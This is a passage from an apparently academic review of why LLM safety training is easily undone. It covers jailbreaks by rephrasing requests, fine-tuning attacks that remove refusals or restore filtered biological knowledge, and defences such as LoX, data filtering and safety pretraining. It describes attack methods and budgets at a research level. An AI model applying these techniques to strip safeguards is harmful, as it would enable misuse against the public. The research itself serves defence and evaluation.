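Reliance on wording can also make a model comply when it should refuse. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, put the same harmful requests to 16 models in eight grammatical forms. They counted a request as successful if at least one of ten answers was harmful. The success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the worst form than for the plain command, and it rose even in the models with 70 billion parameters. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states for commands alone detected harm about equally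 well in every form, so the internal states encoded the harm even when the models complied.

Klerings and colleagues suspected that refusals are sensitive to grammar because most prompts in the training data are commands. In Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set, 87 per cent of English prompts are commands, judged by their last sentence. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B twice, once with safety requests phrased as commands and once with safety requests in varied forms. Training on varied forms cut the attack success rate of the worst form from 85 to 8 per cent but raised that of plain commands from 0 to 23 per cent, so the gain across all forms was smaller than the gain for the worst one. Training for deeper refusals, as Qi and colleagues propose, did not remove the sensitivity to grammar, so a model can have deep refusals that still depend on the wrong cues.

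None of these experiments measures how fast later fine-tuning removes refusals, so the link to durability is an inference. Training on Alpaca's ordinary requests would teach the model to comply with much of the wording it had learned to associate with refusal. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning data damaged guardrails more when it resembled the safety data, even if it was entirely harmless, which is consistent with this explanation.

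If a developer moved the same data into pretraining, the accidental pairing would move with it. Ordinary web text might dilute the pairing, since it uses the same phrases in many other settings, and Klerings and colleagues suggest earlier training partly because it generalises better. A clearer prediction is that safety training should last longer if its data includes harmful requests in many forms, along with answers to harmless requests that resemble them. Adding reasons to each refusal may not be enough. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings made models more sensitive to superficial cues even when they contained no refusal.

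### Few directions in the weights

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) locate the weakness in the model's parameters. Safety training adds a change $\Delta W$ to each weight matrix $W_{\text{base}}$. They argue that a few directions within this change account for most of the model's safety, and that later fine-tuning weakens these same directions.

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits $\Delta W$ into independent directions in order of size. For a Llama-2-7B that had gone through preference training on 65,600 examples, the six largest directions in each matrix were enough to reproduce the aligned model's ASR to within one percentage point. Perin and colleagues then made the model more robust without any further training, by adding more of the same six directions:

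$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + 1.25\,\mathrm{Proj}_6(\Delta W),$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_6$ keeps only the part of the change that lies in those directions. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the ASR was 7 per cent instead of 52, and after fine-tuning on harmful examples 9 per cent instead of 63. Training the model to be an obedient agent still brought it to 42.3 per cent. Most of these rates come from only 100 test requests, but the larger differences are well beyond chance.

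*When Safety Routing Breaks* reaches a similar view by examining the model's activations. It proposes that pretraining gives the model representations of harmful content, and that safety training routes them to a refusal near the output. Copying the final layer's activations from a safe model into one that had lost its safety restored 96.9 per cent of the lost preference for refusal words. After benign fine-tuning on 100 examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero.

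Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the important directions belong to safety alone. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update that lay in the leading directions of the earlier safety training. Both the mathematics training and the harmful training were more effective in these directions than in random ones. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the data, removing the same directions from the update reduced both harm and mathematical skill. Any change in these directions appears to have a large effect. This undermines defences that try to protect a separate safety region, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that safety can depend on a few directions that other tasks also use, in which case ordinary fine-tuning is more likely to disturb it.

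The change could be so narrow because safety training is too brief to spread it further. If so, using the same data in pretraining should change more directions, and the effect should last longer. Another possibility is that refusal is easy to learn, in which case it will occupy few directions at whatever stage it is taught. Under either explanation, different data should help if the model needs more directions to learn it.

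### A character that pretraining already supplied

A base model can continue a text in the voice of almost any speaker. Post-training may only select one of these voices, the polite assistant, which refuses some requests as part of its character. The central concept in this explanation is the alignment prior, which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) define in *Alignment Pretraining* as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona.

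Rathi and Radford (2026) come close to claiming that post-training only selects when they write, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, that it "simply elicits" what pretraining has supplied, but they mean capabilities. *AlphaAlign* (2025) reports large safety gains from fewer than 200 steps of reinforcement learning, with labels that marked only whether a request was harmful. That suggests the training drew on an understanding the model already had, but it doesn't show that this understanding takes the form of a character.

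The account does explain why safety is easy to remove, since a model that easily takes on one role can easily be given a different one. For instance, fine-tuning on ten examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo take on the role of an obedient agent.

Moving refusals unchanged into pretraining would teach the model that some speakers refuse, which helps only if the model later takes on the role of such a speaker. Text that describes how AI systems behave and why should help more, because it changes the characters the model can adopt. The selection of a character might still fail just as soon. The benefit would appear mainly afterwards, when the model falls back on a safer range of behaviour than it otherwise would.

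### The predictions side by side

The table treats each explanation as if it were the only cause. The entries are inferences from these explanations, and few of the sources state them outright. "Longer" means that safety withstands more fine-tuning.

| Explanation | Same data, early instead of late | More data at the same stage | Richer content, same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | Longer | Little gain if it still comes late | Little gain if it still comes late |
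| Small scale | No difference | Longer | No difference |
| Constraint | Longer, since pretraining has no reference model | Little gain under a KL penalty; some if extra updates carry the model further | Little gain while the constraint holds |
| First tokens | No difference | No difference if refusals keep the same form | Longer if some refusals start partway through an answer |
| Surface cues | Little difference | Little difference if the wording stays alike | Longer if requests vary and similar harmless ones get answers |
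| Few directions | Longer only if early training spreads over more directions | Longer if the extra data strengthens those directions | Longer if the content needs more directions |
| Selected character | Little difference | Little difference | A safer character to fall back on if the content comes in pretraining; little difference if late |

Some evidence on the middle column already exists. Perin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B preference training on 22,500 or 65,600 examples and then fine-tuned it on GSM8K. The ASR was 33 per cent with the smaller set and 15 per cent with the larger. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compared training on 256 refusals with training on about 10,000. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 85.7 per cent with the smaller set and 59.6 per cent with the larger, but for Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 72.4 and 67.5. So the number of examples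 matters at a late stage, though the size of the effect varies a good deal between models. Elasticity and the few-directions account both predict an improvement, and a looser version of the constraint explanation would too, since more examples also meant more updates.

The late refusals of Qi and colleagues and the varied requests of Klerings and colleagues support the richer-content explanation, because both changed behaviour without changing the training stage. Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that varied refusals outlast uniform ones also supports it. These results count against any explanation based on timing alone, but they don't show that timing is irrelevant, because several causes can operate at once.

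Safety pretraining changes several things at once, so greater robustness in a safety-pretrained model than in an ordinary one would be consistent with almost every row. Testing the first column on its own would give the most informative result. If the effect of identical data lasted longer when the data was taught early, neither the elasticity theorem nor the first-tokens account could explain it.

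### Durability, starting level and rate of loss

To put a number on tamper resistance, define the durability of a safeguard as the fewest fine-tuning steps that push the ASR above a chosen threshold. If $p_n$ is the ASR after $n$ steps and $\tau$ is the threshold,

$$D(\tau) = \min\{\,n : p_n > \tau\,\}.$$

A step is one update of the parameters. When Qi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two steps, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six. The model's durability was therefore one or two steps with a threshold of 20 per cent, and three or four with a threshold of 50 per cent.

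A model can be durable because it starts at a lower level of compliance or because it loses safety more slowly. Suppose base model A complies with 40 per cent of harmful requests and base model B with 10 per cent. Safety training multiplies the odds of compliance by $e^{-4}$ in both, the form that the KL-constrained optimum takes. Model A's odds fall from $0.4/0.6 = 0.667$ to $0.0122$, a rate of 1.2 per cent, and model B's rate falls to 0.2 per cent. Fine-tuning then multiplies the odds by $e^{3}$ in both models, which raises model A's rate to about 20 per cent and model B's to about 4 per cent.

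Both models lost exactly 3 in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so model B's safety training was no harder to undo. Model B now looks five times as safe only because its base model was safer to begin with.

Model C has the same base rate and safety training as A but loses safety half as fast, so the same fine-tuning multiplies its odds by only $e^{1.5}$.

| Model | Base model | After safety training | After fine-tuning | After twice as much fine-tuning |
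|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1.2% | 20% | 83% |
| B: lower level | 10% | 0.2% | 4% | 45% |
| C: slower loss | 40% | 1.2% | 5% | 20% |

B and C are almost level after the first round but far apart after the second, so an experimenter who stopped after the first would miss most of the difference.

Counting steps does not remove the problem by itself. If each step adds $r$ to the log-odds, the durability is about

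$$D(\tau) \approx \frac{\operatorname{logit}(\tau) - \operatorname{logit}(p_0)}{r}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

rounded up to a whole step. The starting level appears in the numerator and the rate in the denominator. Let each step add 0.5 for A and B and 0.25 for C. At a threshold of 20 per cent, the three models last 7, 10 and 13 steps. At a threshold of 5 per cent they last 3, 7 and 6, so B now outlasts C. A low base rate buys the same few extra steps at any threshold, whereas slower loss pays off more as the threshold rises. A single durability figure therefore needs the starting level beside it, and preferably the whole curve.

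Real curves are less regular than the example's. In the experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the log-odds rose by 2.9 over the first two steps, 2.4 over the next two and 0.8 over the last two, so the rate was roughly constant until most of the safety had gone. The example also assumes that every request has the same odds. Actual models are more likely to refuse some requests than others, so the log-odds of an average ASR only approximate what happens to each request.

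The results in *When Safety Routing Breaks* are a reason not to judge the durability of safety training by a model's ASR before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the ASR of the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. The version trained on 256 additional refusals started lower, at zero, but ended higher, at 85.7 per cent. Both Qwen models with extra refusals also started at zero and ended with a higher ASR than the Qwen model without them. These are averages of two runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

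A score of zero is a further problem because its log-odds are undefined. A model that complies with none of 330 requests could have a true rate of up to about 0.9 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Two models with true rates of 0.2 and 0.001 per cent could easily both score zero, although they are more than 5 apart in log-odds. The 256-refusal and 10,000-refusal models may differ in this way, so their different results don't establish different rates of loss. A continuous measure would help. *When Safety Routing Breaks* uses one in its analysis of activations, comparing the model's scores for refusal and compliance words at the first position of the answer.

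### What a fair test holds fixed

To isolate the effect of timing, an experimenter would train two models on the same safety data, with the same number of safety tokens, but at different stages of training. Everything else would be identical, including the post-training, the attack budget and the decoding method.

Matching token counts across training stages is difficult. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens when they added text throughout base training, but 500 million when they added it only near the end. Their comparison reflects what a developer would plausibly do at each stage, but it varies both timing and amount. Repetition also has to be controlled, since training on a small set of refusals five times is not equivalent to training once on five times as many different ones.

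Refusals in post-training usually appear in a dialogue template. A developer who rewrites them as web articles for pretraining changes the content as well as the training stage, because format is part of the content. Subject matter can differ too. Tice and colleagues added text about deception and power-seeking by AI systems to pretraining, while their post-training safety data concerned misuse and toxicity. They acknowledge that this mismatch complicates a direct comparison between the two kinds of training.

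Every model received the same post-training. Without that step, a difference between base models could reflect refusals learned later. But identical post-training can leave two models at different starting levels, as with models A and B. The experimenter could instead train each model until both reach the same ASR, though they would then receive different amounts of post-training. Running both designs would be best, since the first shows what a developer would gain in practice and the second is better for comparing rates of loss.

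An attack budget includes the number of examples, the data, the learning rate, the batch size and the choice of which parameters to train. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless data sets, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent with dialogue summaries but only to 3.3 per cent with the mathematics problems in GSM8K. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage, so the effect of mathematics evidently depends on the set-up. The test is unequal if the fine-tuning data resemble one model's safety data more than the other's.

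The choice of which parameters to fine-tune can change which model is safest. With full fine-tuning, the Llama model trained on 10,000 extra refusals was safest. *When Safety Routing Breaks* then repeated its fine-tuning on 100 examples with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This time the untreated model had the lowest ASR, at 2.4 per cent, against 11 per cent for the model with 10,000 extra refusals and 24.5 per cent for the one with 256. An experimenter should therefore compare the models under more than one kind of attack, keeping each kind identical across models.

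Decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, can change the ASR without any training. Qi and colleagues raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 54.9 per cent on the 330 instructions by trying different decoding settings. The number of attempts also matters. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 4 per cent of the time, at least one of ten succeeds about 34 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent per attempt, that rises to about 89 per cent. With ten attempts, the ASRs of models A and B would therefore differ by a factor of less than three instead of five.

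A fair test should measure general ability as well as safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples left the Llama models scoring 28 to 31 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25. The untreated model's ASR was 71.2 per cent at that point, slightly lower than the 75.4 per cent after 100 examples, but with MMLU scores so close to chance, this drop is not good evidence that its safety recovered.

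## Removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data

If unsafe information is as hard to remove from a trained model as Maini and colleagues argue, a developer should delete the documents that contain it before training begins. Data filtering of this kind is meant to leave the model with nothing useful to say if it complies with a dangerous request, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse.

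In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training language models from scratch with and without text on hazardous biology. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, an open research group, and the UK AI Security Institute.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. Its questions cover facts that are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

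The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as relevant. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. More than 90 per cent of documents pass this stage, so the slower second stage examines only the rest. It is a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, that estimates whether a flagged document contains the target knowledge. Building the filter and running it over the whole corpus added 0.83 per cent to the compute needed for training.

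The blocklist alone removes too much. On labelled test documents, it caught 98 per cent of the relevant ones, but 42 to 56 per cent of what it flagged was irrelevant, depending on the test set. O'Brien and colleagues accepted these false positives for their strong filter, which skips the classifier and deletes everything the blocklist flags. It removes 8.4 per cent of documents in pretraining and 9.4 per cent in midtraining. Their weak filter is identical in pretraining but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removes 5 per cent.

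Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data that included many scientific papers. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once to reach the same total. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both biology tests in the table.

| Model | Biology, robust multiple choice | Biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
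|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The robust test leaves out 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. Such shortcuts are common in WMDP-Bio, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. In the cloze test, the researchers give the model each answer separately, compute the probability it assigns to each, and count the most probable as its choice.

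Filtering removed nearly all of the measurable knowledge on the cloze test, but about half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing on the multiple-choice test. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at comparing options. Training on nearly 100,000 more multiple-choice documents raised the weakly filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about 2 points each, so the gap between them isn't due to a difference in practice with the format. The difference between the two filters on this test is within sampling error for 868 questions.

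However, even the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one scored above 50 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scores 64.6 per cent on the robust questions.

### Fine-tuning on the missing papers

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it on whatever its developer left out, so O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 24,453 biology papers from the collection that the WMDP questions are based on. The attack took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran it four times per model, twice on all parameters and twice with LoRA, and averaged the results. Measured by steps times batch size, it was more than twice as large as any earlier attack they could find on this kind of knowledge.

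For comparison, they protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking. This post-training method preserves a model's internal activations on harmless text and pushes its activations on hazardous text away from their original pattern, so the model can no longer process the subject properly. A variant also disturbs the activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour.

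Before the fine-tuning attack, the models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on multiple choice and slightly higher on the cloze test. According to EleutherAI's companion article, *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning raised every model's score. Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of fine-tuning, and the score quickly returned to the unfiltered model's level, while the filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. O'Brien and colleagues put filtering's advantage over post-training defences at more than a factor of ten. The filtered models regained the knowledge more slowly, and a lower starting point can't explain their advantage, since the models with circuit breaking had started lower on multiple choice.

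The contrast was even clearer when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on benign Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. The filtered models, which act as a control, learned nothing relevant from the articles, so the models with circuit breaking must have had the answers in their weights all along.

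O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the conference version of *Deep Ignorance* that the attack was still modest in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost, and 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the number the models had already trained on. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one such run at about 50 dollars, provided the attacker already has suitable data.

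O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle for an attacker. They note that WMDP cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and that a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But the 200,000 dollars also paid for exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. EleutherAI claims only that filtering makes a model resistant. It doesn't expect filtering to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little of it.

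It is also unclear how much of the lost performance the attack restored. Maiwald and colleagues write that up to 10,000 steps can recover it, whereas EleutherAI describes the filtered models as still behind. They may be using different baselines. Fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so a filtered model could match the original unfiltered model and still trail one trained on the same papers. O'Brien and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't state the final scores.

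### Facts in the prompt and false facts in training

A user can also supply missing facts in the prompt, without changing the model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 new questions, each answerable from the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

Adding circuit breaking to filtered models helped. They failed to answer even when the prompt included the abstract, and they resisted prompts containing sixteen worked examples better than models with filtering alone. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the papers and then supplied the abstracts, no defence or combination of defences worked.

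They suggest that people who can search for the right document may need little help from a model, because they could read it themselves. This is a fair point about someone who wants a single fact, but it is weaker for someone who wants an AI agent to find many documents, combine them and plan the work. The test also gave the models the answers, so it doesn't show whether a model could work out a missing fact from the related science left in its training data. A more capable model would presumably be better at that.

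O'Brien and colleagues tested whether false beliefs protect a model better than ignorance, since an attacker would have to correct the false beliefs first. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and added the rewritten papers to midtraining. The false papers slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but on the other tests they were more likely to raise the filtered models' scores than to lower them. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better, and that thousands of separately written errors did not teach a coherent false belief.

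### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise because an otherwise harmless article may contain one hazardous sentence, and a model can learn from such short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

Rathi and Radford cite this example as a reason to filter individual tokens. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while leaving biology intact. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the pretraining text. Under loss masking, the model still reads the marked tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering damaged medical prediction as much as document filtering did, but damaged biology less.

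To see how the effect changes with scale, Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They express the effect as a slowdown in compute. If a filtered model trained with compute $C$ has loss $L$ on medical text, and an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with compute $C_0(L)$, then the slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}.$$

For the largest models, the slowdown $S$ was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

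The larger figure probably involves some extrapolation. Rathi and Radford used compute-optimal training, in which compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Their smallest model would then have used about 1/870 of the largest model's compute, so an unfiltered model using 1/7,000 would be smaller than any they trained. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, a result that doesn't depend on this calculation.

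Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce random-looking activations in response to unwanted text. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. The RMU model started with a much higher medical loss than the filtered models, but most of the difference disappeared almost immediately. As with circuit breaking, the model trained with the post-training method was less capable at first but recovered faster.

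The figure for document filtering is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered documents and found a more than tenfold advantage. Several differences could contribute. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a different post-training method, measured text prediction instead of exam answers, required full recovery, and gave each model the learning rate at which it recovered fastest. Whatever the explanation, document filtering doesn't always give a tenfold advantage.

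Filtering might also make refusals harder to teach, if a model has to understand a subject to know when to decline. Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model generalised poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learned to distinguish material they had trained on from material they hadn't. That would be enough to refuse every question in a field, but not to choose which of them to refuse.

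### Protein models at five sizes

Protein language models are trained on sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually release the weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of the common ESM-2 design, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model processed about 315 billion tokens and learned to fill in hidden amino acids. The broadest filter on the training data removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, which made up 4.8 per cent of the entries. The narrowest removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 per cent.

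Filtering hurt the larger models' performance on viral proteins more. One test scores models by the rank correlation between their predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 for unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23. Most of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, predictions worsened mostly for those families.

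They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences for up to 5,000 steps, or 1.3 billion tokens, and recorded when each model matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the compute this took, in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ operations). The figures are ranges because the models were tested only at intervals. The middle column covers proteins from viruses that infect bacteria and from unclassified viruses. Performance on these took longer to recover than performance on proteins from dangerous pathogens.

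| Parameters | Predicting viral sequences | Predicting effects of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

Even the most expensive recovery would cost less than 80 dollars at current rental prices. It took less than half a per cent of the model's pretraining compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The data for viral proteins are mostly public, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and the right data.

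Larger models improved more with each step of fine-tuning, but they had a wider gap to close, so they needed more tokens overall. The share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery therefore grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it shrank. Different training budgets may explain the disagreement. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number of pretraining tokens. Compute-optimal training gives larger models more, so a fixed amount of fine-tuning is a smaller fraction of the total.

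Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored some ability, unlike in the Wikipedia experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered model with 3 billion parameters on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which still scored 0.091 higher than the filtered one. Related knowledge can evidently replace part of what a filter removes. These results come from one training run per model, so small differences between model sizes are uncertain.

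### Filtering in released models

Large developers also filter their pretraining data but disclose little about it. *Deep Ignorance* cites statements from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic about filtering harmful text, and reports that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, or how well the filter had worked. In August 2025, OpenAI also reported extensive fine-tuning attacks on its open-weight gpt-oss models, but didn't give the number of steps or examples, so readers can't compare its results with the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance*.

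In an experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that filtering can weaken a model in one subject while leaving its other abilities largely intact.

Some developers of biology models specify what they exclude from the training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. ESM3's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of their protein model, which made it substantially worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Black and colleagues (2025) later improved some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes. Nobody knows what share of the lost ability they restored,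 because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison.

### Absent and suppressed knowledge

Filtering is weaker support than it may seem for the view that safety lasts longer when developers build it in early, because an attacker faces a different task with a filtered model than with one that has learned to refuse. The attacker has to supply the facts that the filtered model lacks, but only has to get the refusing model to use facts it already has.

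A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an exam covers $N$ unrelated facts, of which the attacker's training data contain $m$. Let $a$ be the score of a model that knows the subject and $c$ the score from guessing. After fine-tuning,

$$A_{\text{absent}} = c + (a - c)\,\frac{m}{N}, \qquad A_{\text{suppressed}} \approx a.$$

The second score doesn't depend on $m$, because a model that resumes answering some questions will probably answer the others too. If $a$ is 43 per cent, $c$ is 25 per cent and the data covers a tenth of the facts, the filtered model reaches about 27 per cent and the other model returns to 43 per cent. In benign fine-tuning $m$ is zero, and the formula matches what O'Brien and colleagues found with the Wikipedia articles. Real facts overlap, so the protein model could recover some ability from related data.

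Nearly every explanation of shallow safety predicts this result. If safety training is a wrapper, removing it from a filtered model exposes no hazardous knowledge. If models are elastic and tend to return to their pretrained state, a filtered model returns to a state without that knowledge. If training keeps the model close to a reference model, the reference model lacks the knowledge too. If refusals affect only the first few tokens, a model forced to begin with a compliant opening still can't complete the answer correctly. Fine-tuning can make the model play an obedient character, but playing that character doesn't give it the missing knowledge.

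The same conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. For two explanations $E_1$ and $E_2$ and a result $D$,

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid D)}{P(E_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid E_1)}{P(D \mid E_2)} \times \frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)}.$$

When both explanations make the result almost certain, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, so the result barely changes how likely one explanation is relative to the other. Someone who thinks timing doesn't affect how durable refusals are should also expect filtered models to resist fine-tuning.

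*Deep Ignorance* removed hazardous text from both pretraining and midtraining for all its filtered models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Comparing a model trained on hazardous text only in pretraining with one trained on the same text only in midtraining would show whether knowledge learned late is easier to suppress.

The Wikipedia result does support one premise of the lateness account, that post-training can hide knowledge without erasing it, and so does work on distillation by Lee and colleagues (2025). In their method, a developer applies unlearning to a model and then trains a new one from scratch to imitate it. According to Rathi and Radford, the new model can match one trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues report that the suppression was robust to attacks of up to 500 steps in new models of up to 500 million parameters. The unlearned model and its imitator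 behave alike in ordinary use, but only the first has ever had the dangerous knowledge in its weights. That history seems to be why the knowledge is easy to restore in the unlearned model.

This doesn't imply that a refusal learned in pretraining would be hard to remove, because an attacker would still only have to change the model's willingness to comply. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering protects durably against precise knowledge but not against inclinations such as a readiness to comply.

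One result from the protein models bears more directly on whether late learning is shallow. Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest filtered model's viral abilities by fine-tuning, then trained both it and the unfiltered model further on measurements from non-viral proteins only. The two finished within 0.003 of each other on both viral and non-viral proteins. The restored model had learned about viruses only at the end, from at most 1.3 billion tokens, yet its knowledge survived this harmless fine-tuning as well as the knowledge the unfiltered model had acquired throughout pretraining. If everything learned late and from comparatively little data were fragile, the restored model should have fallen behind. But 1.3 billion tokens is a lot of fine-tuning, the later training may have been too brief to expose a difference, and the experiment tested knowledge of proteins rather than a habit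 of refusing.

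## Teaching refusal and moral reasons during pretraining

Data filtering does little about harmful requests that need no special facts, such as a request for a threatening letter. In these cases, safety depends on whether the model is inclined to help. Maini and colleagues tried to shape that inclination by pretraining SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on web text that they had rated for harm and partly rewritten as explanations, refusals and moral lessons. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) describes SafeLM as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model. Much of the evidence on teaching refusals early therefore comes from this one model.

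### From harmful web pages to lessons

GPT-4o-mini first rated a sample of web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5, with a short reason for each rating. Two classifiers that cost less to run, a 7-billion-parameter language model and a small text-embedding model, then scored the full corpus. Maini and colleagues used the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful text but raises more false alarms. Another language model they tried but didn't choose gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing potential radiation exposure.

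Pages with a score of 0 stayed unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the harm, in a dozen formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten text totaled more than 100 billion tokens. The team's laboratory, locuslab, reports a pretraining total of 600 billion tokens in its model card, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*.

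Maini and colleagues turned the worst pages, those scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, so the training data included refusals by students and teachers as well as assistants. They then used Llama to rewrite the dialogues as articles with a moral lesson, in the style of an educational website.

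Finally, Maini and colleagues inserted a special warning token at random positions in unsafe text, but never in safe text. The token made up 5 per cent of each unsafe sequence; rates of 3 and 10 per cent worked less well. A model that has learned this pattern should give the token a probability of roughly 5 per cent in the middle of a harmful passage and close to zero elsewhere, so that probability can serve as a built-in detector of harmful text.

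Their decoding method, SafeBeam, uses this detector. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers at once, extends each with likely next tokens, and retains the most probable results. SafeBeam adds a check. For every extended answer $y'$ it computes

$$p(\tau \mid y'),$$

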